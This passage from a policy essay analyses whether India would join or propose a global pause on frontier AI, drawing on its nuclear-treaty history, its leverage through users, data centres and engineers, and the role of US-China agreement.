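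India has a stronger economic interest in a pause than its official position suggests. Existing models could keep helping farmers, doctors and teachers, and many Indian organisations don't yet make full use of them. Outsourcing clients could still demand discounts based on today's models, but the next round of discounts would probably be smaller. The main drawback would be the delay to any medical or scientific advances that need better models.

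India's history with nuclear tests suggests it could either accept or reject a global agreement on frontier AI. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, when India had no bomb. In 1996 India refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which let the existing nuclear powers keep their arsenals with no deadline for disarmament. A country that is behind has reason to want the leaders to stop, but it will also worry about staying behind forever.

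A pause limited to frontier models would ease that worry, because Indian developers could keep improving their models up to the agreed level. India would probably join such a pause if the United States and China had already agreed to it and existing models stayed available. India is much less likely to propose one, for the same reasons that it has not tried to slow AI so far.

### How much leverage does India have?

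India's large number of AI users gives developers a reason to listen to its government. OpenAI, for example, began offering Indians a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan in November 2025. The offer shows that the company was eager for Indian users, but also that many of them were not yet paying much. Blocking ChatGPT would hurt India's own businesses and risk American retaliation, so a narrower threat, such as fining a developer that hid an intrusion into an Indian system, would be more credible.

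Data centres will give India more leverage once companies have built them, because the companies can't move buildings and power connections abroad. Before that, they can choose another country. India also wants the investment, so it would be reluctant to impose conditions that would drive it away.

India's engineers are valuable to AI companies, but the government can't easily use them as leverage in negotiations because they can work for foreign employers from Bengaluru or move to California. They could help India more directly by staffing a good testing institute, whose findings other governments would want.

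India's standing among developing countries is probably its most useful asset in negotiations. India attracted many new countries to the New Delhi Declaration, and it can talk to both the United States and China. But those countries endorsed a text that required little of them, and many may prefer China's offer of open models and training. India would have more influence if it brought them a specific proposal, such as incident reporting combined with money for cyber defence.

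Together these assets could win India some favourable terms and a role in drafting an agreement, but they are not enough to make American or Chinese developers slow down.

### Would India's membership matter?

An agreement between the United States and China would matter far more than India's signature. Most frontier developers are in those two countries, and American companies design the best chips. A limit enforced by both governments would cover most frontier development even if India stayed out, but India's support would do little to slow development if either refused. Negotiators therefore have good reason to begin with the United States and China.

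The case for including India is that a large country outside the agreement could host development that members had restricted. Google plans a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam with about a gigawatt of power. If the whole site ran H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, it could hold about 700,000. They could perform 10²⁷ calculations in about 41 days, while the IndiaAI Mission's GPUs would need more than two years. Foreign-owned data centres in India could therefore matter to a training limit long before Indian developers did.

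The United States could prevent much of this by applying its rules to American companies abroad and controlling chip exports. These measures would work less well if other countries learned to make competitive chips or developers found ways to train good models with far less computing power. India could also weaken an agreement without hosting anything, by buying models from developers that ignored the rules or by encouraging other developing countries to stay out.

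The Montreal Protocol on ozone dealt with a similar problem by combining help for members with trade restrictions on countries that stayed out. An AI agreement could offer members chips, models and testing support, and restrict sales of advanced chips to non-members. India depends on foreign chips, so this would put pressure on it to join. Pressure without benefits could fail, since the nuclear restrictions imposed after India's 1974 test did not make it give up its nuclear programme.

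India's acceptance would also depend on who wrote the terms. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves before asking others to sign. If the United States and China did the same for AI, India might object even to terms that restricted it little. They could reduce that risk by giving India a part in setting the thresholds and deciding when to change them.
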